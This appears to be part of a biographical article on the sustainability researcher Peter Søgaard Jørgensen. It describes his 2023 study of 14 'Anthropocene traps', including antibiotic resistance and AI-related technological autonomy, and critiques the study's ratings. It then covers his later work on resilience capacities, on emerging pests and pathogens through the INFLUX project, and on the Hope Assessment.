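| Global | Growth-for-growth: institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | Growth without gains in well-being | 4 | Growing |
| Global | Overshoot: material growth crosses environmental tipping points | Climate change | 4 | Growing |
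| Global | Division: global cooperation is unstable | International conflicts | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Global | Contagion: shocks and diseases spread through global connections | Pandemics | 4 | Growing |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in: past investment makes change costly | Fossil fuel infrastructure | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Technology | Chemical pollution: long-lasting compounds cause harm | Unassessed chemicals | 4 | Mixed |
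| Technology | Existential technology: arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons | 4 | Mixed |
| Technology | Technological autonomy: automated systems become misaligned with human needs | AI and robotics | 2–3 | Growing |
| Technology | Dis- and misinformation: digital media amplify falsehoods | Post-truth politics | 3–4 | Growing |
| Structural | Short-termism: short-term benefits win over long-term ones | Focus on short-term growth | 4 | Growing |
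| Structural | Overconsumption: consumers are far from the effects of production | Consumption footprints | 4 | Growing |
| Structural | Biosphere disconnect: city dwellers lose sight of ecosystems | Ignorance of the biosphere | 3–4 | Growing |
| Structural | Local social capital loss: online contact weakens communities | Polarisation on social media | 2–3 | Growing |

Eight of the 14 traps are in the trapping phase and four are in or near it, which gives the study's headline figure of 12. Ten have growing indicators.

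Each of the three groups of traps has a different explanation. Global traps come from a cycle that resembles Waring's account. Larger societies allow people to specialise, which raises efficiency and growth. Growth increases the need for resources, which societies obtain through conflict or cooperation. Cooperation connects them into still larger societies, and the cycle starts again. Each step has its own trap, from simplification to contagion.

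Technology traps come from a second cycle, in which people solve a problem with a new technology, the technology causes new problems, and people invent something else to solve those. Inventions also accumulate, so each generation has more of them to combine.

Structural traps are by-products of both cycles. Rapid change makes people forget what conditions used to be like, and long supply chains keep them from seeing the damage their consumption does elsewhere.

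The traps differ greatly in how much harm they have done so far. For the simplification of food production, Jørgensen and his colleagues cite recent increases in hunger in low- and middle-income countries, which climate change makes worse. Growth-for-growth is harder to judge. Across countries, life satisfaction levels off as incomes rise, which on its own would suggest a mild trap, but economic crises and environmental damage add much greater harm.

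### Antibiotic resistance as the worked example

To illustrate the four phases, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues used the subject Søgaard Jørgensen knew best, and cited his 2018 paper on biocide susceptibility.

**Initiation.** People discover antibiotics and synthetic pesticides and begin to use them. At this point the practice is plainly beneficial.

During scaling, hospitals and farms come to depend on antibiotics. When one class begins to fail, they move on to the next. Each replacement solves the immediate problem, so nobody has to change the underlying practice.

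**Masking.** People take antibiotics for granted and forget what infections were like without them. Resistance spreads between countries, but poor monitoring delays the response. A doctor who prescribes unnecessary antibiotics rarely sees the resistant infections they contribute to elsewhere.

**Trapping.** Some bacteria resist every available drug, which may be a tipping point. Health care now depends so heavily on antibiotics that hospitals cannot simply stop using them.

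The last phase adds a social constraint to the biology of the 2018 paper. Modern medicine would still need antibiotics even if susceptible bacteria could recover once people used fewer of them.

The example also shows how an Anthropocene trap differs from a poverty trap. Researchers usually model a trap as a stable state, to which a system returns after a small disturbance. A household in a poverty trap may receive extra income and still end up poor. Resistance never settles into such a state, because bacteria keep evolving and people keep looking for new drugs, but the direction of change is stable. Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors therefore expected many of the traps to need different mathematical models.

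Resistance falls under two of the 14 traps instead of being a separate one. Resistant infections count towards contagion, and the authors cite more than a million deaths from antibiotic resistance as a measure of the harm from chemical pollution. The four phases fit resistance well, but its place under both traps shows how much the traps overlap.

### Where AI stood in 2023

The authors submitted the study in March 2023 and the journal accepted it in August, so the rating of technological autonomy dates from the first year of widespread public use of chatbots. Technological autonomy was one of the two least advanced traps, at phase 2 to 3. The authors judged it was growing because investment was rising and new forms of AI and robotics were appearing, including generative AI and self-driving cars. They considered many of AI's effects largely unknown, and the main harm they could cite was the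 amplification of social biases.

This trap would be hard to leave because people rarely lose a technology completely once they have invented it, and digital storage makes that even less likely. The authors make the same point about nuclear weapons. But people can still control how a technology is used, since the number of nuclear warheads has fallen even though no one has forgotten how to build them.

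Technological autonomy was also judged to worsen eight of the other 13 traps. Division, short-termism and overconsumption were rated the same, and no trap was rated higher. If the ratings are right, a trap that is at an early phase and worsens many others is an obvious place to act first.

AI systems have become far more capable and autonomous since then. Hidden signs of failure define the masking phase, so if greater autonomy makes failures harder to notice, a new assessment would probably put AI at phase 3 rather than phase 2.

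### How much weight the ratings can bear

All 10 members of the focus group co-wrote the study. The three authors who rated the traps also judged how the traps affect one another, and consulted other authors when they disagreed. No independent panel repeated the exercise. A group from another institution, with more engineers or historians and fewer ecologists, might well have produced a different list.

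The choice of traps also affects the headline result that most of the 14 are advanced. People looking for traps tend to think first of those already causing trouble, so the result is not surprising, and it does not show that most global processes are close to lock-in. The trends similarly depend on the choice of indicators. Existential technology has a mixed trend because its indicator is nuclear weapons, and an indicator for engineered pathogens might have shown a different trend.

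The figures for interactions between the traps need the most caution. Each of the 14 traps could affect 13 others, which gives 182 pairs. The authors judged that 87 of these had an effect, but reported 83 as amplifying and 6 as dampening, which adds up to 89. The accompanying percentages, 95% and 5%, would fit 83 and 4, whereas the abstract's 45% and 3% of all pairs would fit 82 and 5. The error is small, and on any of these counts more than nine in ten effects are amplifying. Globaia's *Anthropocene Traps*, an online visualisation, repeats the total of 87 with the 95% and 5%.

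A bigger limitation is that the scale records how confident the authors were about the direction of an effect, but not how large the effect is. It runs from "dampening" through "likely dampening", "neutral or uncertain" and "likely amplifying" to "amplifying". Eight weak effects therefore count for more than one very strong one. The 95 remaining pairs also combine those that have no effect with those that nobody knows enough about.

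The authors called their assessment "a first step" and invited further work and scrutiny. So far, other researchers seem to have used the traps more than they have tested them. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how political events and environmental limits affect each other. It notes a resemblance to the traps but leaves the connection "still to be worked out in detail". The most direct challenge remains Ellis's argument in the same theme issue as the assessment. If societies have repeatedly transformed themselves under pressure, a process that looks locked in may be easier to change than the ratings suggest.

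### The collaborators and the public message

According to the published list of contributions, a few of the study's 13 authors did most of the work. Søgaard Jørgensen led it and wrote the first draft with Avila Ortega. Jansen worked on the methods, data and analysis. Folke, an ecologist, helped develop the idea and obtained funding. The other nine are credited only with reviewing and editing the text, although some also took part in the exercises. The nine include the economist Anne-Sophie Crépin, the physicist Jonathan Donges, Lan Wang-Erlandsson, who studies the global water cycle, and Henrik Österblom, who studies ocean governance.

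When the study came out in November 2023, Søgaard Jørgensen said the human species had been "too successful and, in some ways, too smart for its own future good". In the press release, *New research maps 14 potential evolutionary dead ends for humanity* (2023), he also advised people to spend more time engaging with nature and society and to learn how their actions affect other places. This advice directly addresses the biosphere disconnect trap, but it would do little about nuclear weapons or fossil fuel infrastructure.

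GEDB's *Evolutionary traps for humanity* describes the list of 14 traps as a "first scoping effort". Fox Business ran the much starker headline *Researchers identify 14 'evolutionary traps' that could end humanity*, and its article puts AI near the top. But the study defines a trap by harm to well-being, which can be gradual, and only some of the 14 could plausibly threaten human survival.

### Evolvability

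Animals escape evolutionary traps through genetic change or learning. People can also change their institutions on purpose, and Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors call the capacities this requires evolvability. Biologists use the word for an organism's ability to evolve in new circumstances. In the traps study it covers five capacities:

- **Recognising traps and setting goals.** The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are a start, but they lack clear priorities, a criticism that Søgaard Jørgensen had helped to make in a 2018 paper.
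- **Measurement and foresight.** Governments need measures of well-being and of the natural resources it depends on, as well as of economic output.
- **Reorganising and innovating.** This includes phasing out arrangements that keep a trap in place. The authors think that the international financial institutions founded at Bretton Woods have focused too much on economic growth.
- **Preparing for surprises.** Varied systems with spare capacity and reusable parts are easier to rearrange in a crisis.
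- **Navigating conflict.** Coalitions of willing countries and companies can act while global negotiations continue.

Navigating conflict is the hardest of these if Waring is right that global cooperation lacks a rival group to hold it together. The authors suggest that a shared story might help, with the Earth as a common friend and hostile outer space as a common enemy. They offer no evidence that it would change what governments do.

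Evolvability connects the traps to the Centre's older work on resilience, but in 2023 there was still no way to measure it. The theme issue's editors said the next step was to measure it, and Søgaard Jørgensen later began to examine which known capacities could address which traps.

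## Research and public role since the traps study, 2024 to 2026

In the traps study, Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors named five capacities that might help societies escape the traps, but did not ask whether these would be enough. Resilience researchers already had longer lists, so he next compared those with the traps.

### Can known capacities deal with the traps?

In *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026) examined 23 capacities. Fourteen are adaptive capacities, such as learning from crises, which help a society cope with change and keep functioning. The other nine are transformative capacities, which help a society replace the arrangements that cause the trouble. These nine follow the stages of a reform, from making sense of a problem and building momentum behind an alternative to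 getting people to adopt it and making it routine. Carl Folke and Michele-Lee Moore led the publications that first set out the two lists, in 2003 and 2014, and both joined the new study.

The 14 traps and 23 capacities form 322 pairs. Søgaard Jørgensen and Louis Delannoy, also of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, examined whether the trap in each pair could undermine the capacity, the capacity could prevent or control the trap, or both. They called the last case a coevolutionary race. For example, an agency that plans decades ahead can counter short-termism, but politicians who think only of the next election may close it. The two wrote a short reason for each judgement, and their colleague Sofia Maniatakou reviewed them all.

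The published version found that ten of the traps could undermine 18 of the 23 capacities. *Navigating the polycrisis*, the 2024 preprint by Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and Maniatakou, had counted 17.

| | Transformative capacities | Adaptive capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 9 | 14 |
| Threatened by at least one trap | 9 | 9 |
| Could hinder the formation of traps in general | 6 | 4 |
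| Links to specific traps they could address | 22 | 24 |
| Traps they mainly address | Technology (11 links) and global (10) | Structural (15 links) |

Transformative capacities are more exposed than adaptive ones because large reforms need many people to agree and cooperate. Four traps threaten the capacity to build momentum and three threaten adoption, while every other capacity faces fewer. Misinformation makes it harder to agree on what is happening, conflict keeps countries from adopting a solution together, and climate disruption can unsettle a new arrangement before it becomes routine. The main threats to adaptive capacities are short-termism and people's disconnection from the biosphere.

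Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors recommend building the capacities to adapt and to transform together, since the two mostly address different traps. They think these capacities can often support each other. Institutions that preserve the memory of past crises and look far ahead could weaken short-termism, which would make larger reforms easier. Some earlier research had suggested that adaptation can get in the way of transformation. Farmers who cope well with drought, for example, may see less reason to change what they grow. The co-authors also suggest that governments scan for combinations of crises, slow or sudden, that might derail their plans. They warn that many conventional "resilience building" programmes erode resilience.

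The case for combining the two is reasonable, but the numbers behind it are expert judgements about how traps could undermine capacities and how capacities could stop traps, not observations of these effects. Like the 2023 ratings, the coding does not distinguish strong effects from weak ones. Most of the capacities come from small and medium-sized case studies, and what helped one community manage its ecosystem may not work for the world economy.

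### The gap around AI

No capacity directly addresses overshoot, and only one addresses technological autonomy, the trap that concerns AI and robotics. The second gap matters more if technological autonomy worsens many of the other traps, as the 2023 ratings suggest.

The method may explain part of the gap. The researchers counted only direct effects, so a capacity that slowed an AI arms race by reducing conflict between countries would not count. The lists are also old and were written mainly with people and ecosystems in mind. Research on aviation safety or arms control might have supplied more capacities that apply to AI. The finding is better evidence that resilience research has neglected automated systems than that little can be done about them. *Beyond Iran* (2026), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's article about the study, called it uncertain whether the capacities are sufficient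 for "complex and rapidly evolving technological systems".

Apart from this work, Søgaard Jørgensen seems to have said little or nothing publicly about AI since 2024. His colleagues have said more. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) discusses how AI could speed up research on climate change, biodiversity loss and other environmental problems. Delannoy and three co-authors of the traps study contributed, but Søgaard Jørgensen did not. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises* (2025), the authors conclude that the world must not miss this opportunity. Their view is compatible with the traps study, in which every trap begins as something useful, but the emphasis is very different.

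The Young Academy of Sweden, to which he belongs, also responded to a government commission's 2025 AI roadmap, calling for open competition for research money and more academic expertise in decisions. Four other members were responsible for the response.

### How others have used the traps

Orfeu Bertolami and Ricardo Elísio, physicists at the University of Porto, have made the most technical use so far of the idea of Anthropocene traps, which partly inspired their model in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries*. The model has nine kinds of event, including economic growth, war and harmful technology, and nine environmental variables taken from the planetary boundaries. A table of numbers between −1 and 1 sets how strongly each event and each variable affect each other.

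In the simplest case there is one crisis, which grows as *E* = *A*e^(*Bt*), and one environmental variable, *h*. The model then gives

d²*h*/d*t*² = −*R* × *A*e^(*Bt*)

where *R* is the number from the table. If *R* is negative, environmental damage eventually grows exponentially too, at the same rate *B* as the crisis. Bertolami and Elísio present this runaway as one of their main results, but it follows directly from assuming that the crisis grows exponentially. They also chose the events and their starting strengths somewhat arbitrarily. The model shows how one could express trap-like processes in mathematics, and does not test whether the 14 traps exist or how far they have advanced.

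Globaia's online explainer now covers the resilience capacities as well as the traps. *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (2025) lists the traps study as its first reference.

Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors mention two alternative ways to describe a polycrisis. One emphasises a single process, the growing connections between global systems, and the other looks for general patterns that recur at many scales. Their own list of traps is longer and more specific, which makes it more useful for identifying particular problems but also leaves more room to argue about what belongs on it.

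### INFLUX: what happens after a pest or disease appears

The traps study was partly a by-product of INFLUX, a narrower project on emerging pests and pathogens, such as a new virus, an insect that reaches a new continent or a bacterium that has become resistant. Søgaard Jørgensen won the grant for INFLUX in the European Research Council's 2021 round. GEDB announced the sum, €1.5 million, in early 2022, and work began that July.

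He expected more of these organisms because people are moving into new habitats, trade and travel carry species further, and reliance on pesticides and antimicrobial drugs favours resistant variants. In Stockholm Resilience Centre (2022), he said that understanding their effects on society "must be made an urgent priority". Researchers had no formal way to follow those effects from the first outbreak to the lasting changes it causes.

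The hypothesis, according to *Exploring how emerging pests and pathogens disrupt human society* on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results, is that new pests and pathogens commonly interact with larger social and environmental problems, and that small differences in local conditions influence whether and how this happens. To test it, he planned a database of up to 1,600 microbes, insects and other arthropods, and plant pests. The project examines what makes them emerge, what follows from attempts to control them, which effects last, and whether those effects make further outbreaks more likely.

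The fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars destroy maize and other crops, served as a trial. It has spread rapidly across Africa, Asia and Oceania since 2016. For her master's thesis in 2023, Kathryn Bjorklund, now one of Jørgensen's doctoral students, traced the moth's effects using computer-assisted analysis of online news. News reports can reveal effects that official statistics leave out, such as a government's response to a failed harvest, but they are less complete where few journalists work.

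Another study, led by Victor Galaz, linked large financial actors to areas with a high risk of diseases passing from animals to people. If the same investors have influence in many of these areas, they could help reduce the risk without waiting for each government to act. The team also mapped the causes of antibiotic resistance as a network, separating immediate causes from more distant ones, to see where policies support or obstruct each other.

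The project's most direct evidence on policy concerns antibiotic resistance. *Association between national action and trends in antibiotic resistance* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Nguyen Thanh and colleagues, 2025) compared the action governments reported taking with changes in resistance in 73 countries from 2000 to 2023. Small increases in action were associated with less harmful trends, but only high levels of action were associated with a fall in resistance. Most countries, rich and poor, reported doing more than in 2016, while a third reported doing less.

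These results support the 2016 *Nature* appeal's argument that national commitments matter, and suggest that modest plans will slow resistance without reversing it. They do not show that government action caused the better trends, because countries that act more may also have better hospitals and cleaner water, and because governments described their own performance. Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors say the main limitations are uneven data and differences in when countries acted.

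A database of national shocks from 1970 to 2022 covers a wider range of crises. According to CORDIS's *Emerging pests and pathogens as a novel lens for unravelling social-ecological cascades*, infectious diseases contributed heavily to the recent increase in reported shocks. Better reporting could account for some of that increase. By the end of 2024 the team was still building the larger database of pests and pathogens, so it had useful case studies but had not tested its hypothesis more generally.

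A newer collaboration, BRIDGE-ABR, also studies conflicts between policies. ReAct leads it with Søgaard Jørgensen and Luong Nguyen Thanh. They are mapping cases in which measures meant to improve people's lives make antibiotic resistance worse, or the reverse.

### Looking for signs of change

Søgaard Jørgensen is also a scientific lead of the Hope Assessment, which collects evidence of people building a better relationship with the rest of nature. The assessment belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' Anthropocene Laboratory, which his traps co-author Henrik Österblom directs. It is not a physical laboratory, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation, one of its two funders. The Academy's *Work has started at the Anthropocene Laboratory* lists two research tracks, "empirics of hope" and the links between people and the biosphere.

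The assessment covers eight major societal systems and was still under way in 2026. In an abstract for that year's World Biodiversity Forum in Davos, Søgaard Jørgensen, Ningrum and colleagues (2026) called on researchers and practitioners to build a "living repository" of initiatives that could spread globally. Schill, Ningrum and colleagues (2026) made the same appeal in a companion abstract, *Amplifying initiatives with transformative potentials through a ‘living repository of hope’*. Such a collection can show that change is possible and what forms it takes. To learn why some initiatives spread, the researchers will also need comparable ones that failed, and a call for hopeful examples is unlikely to attract many of those.

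Per Olsson and Michele-Lee Moore led a paper on resistance to reform, with Søgaard Jørgensen and Folke as co-authors. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Three ways to navigate the green backlash* (2026) explains that backlash can come from workers whose industries are closing, from groups with a rival vision of the future, or from powerful companies and institutions protecting their position. These opponents need different responses, because a government can address the grievance of a miner who fears losing a livelihood but cannot answer a disinformation campaign in the same way.

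The authors suggest cultivating hope and imagination, winding down old industries with dignity, which they call "hospicing", and collaborating across deep disagreements, for example through citizens' assemblies. These proposals respond to the capacities study's finding that reforms are most exposed to the traps as they gain momentum and are adopted.

He was also a contributing author to the second EAT-Lancet Commission's report on healthy, sustainable and fair food systems, published in *The Lancet* in 2025 with Johan Rockström as first author. The commission updated its "planetary health diet", which is designed to keep people healthy and food production within environmental limits, and assessed how much food systems contribute to exceeding those limits.

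### The Young Academy, his posts and the book

In May 2024 the Young Academy of Sweden elected Søgaard Jørgensen for a five-year term. Its members come from all disciplines and are elected less than ten years after receiving their doctorates. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Centre researcher Peter Søgaard Jørgensen joins the Young Academy of Sweden*, he said he wanted to give science a stronger voice in society and make it easier for young researchers to work across disciplines, which he had found difficult himself.

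He also compared the cultural change needed for sustainability to the transition from single-celled to multicellular life, in which independent cells became parts of a larger organism and depended on its survival. The comparison shows how much cooperation he thinks is necessary. It is limited because multicellular organisms evolved among rivals and so did not face the "one planet problem" from the Royal Society theme issue.

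The Young Academy of Sweden runs a network programme with Rifo, the Society of Members of Parliament and Researchers, in which researchers and politicians exchange experiences. The academy lists Søgaard Jørgensen among the members involved when the 2025–2026 round opened at the Swedish parliament in October 2025. He also took part in a discussion in March 2025 about how to combine sustainability with excellent research.

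His current employment is less clear. CIBIO, a biodiversity research centre at the University of Porto, lists him as a principal researcher, without a starting date. The Stockholm Resilience Centre still lists him as an associate professor and research theme leader, and called him a "Centre researcher" in May 2026. He may hold both positions or be moving from one to the other. The Stockholm affiliation is better documented.

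His book on evolution and sustainability in the Anthropocene was scheduled for 2022 or 2023 but has not yet appeared. Stockholm University says he is still working on it and names Princeton University Press as the publisher.
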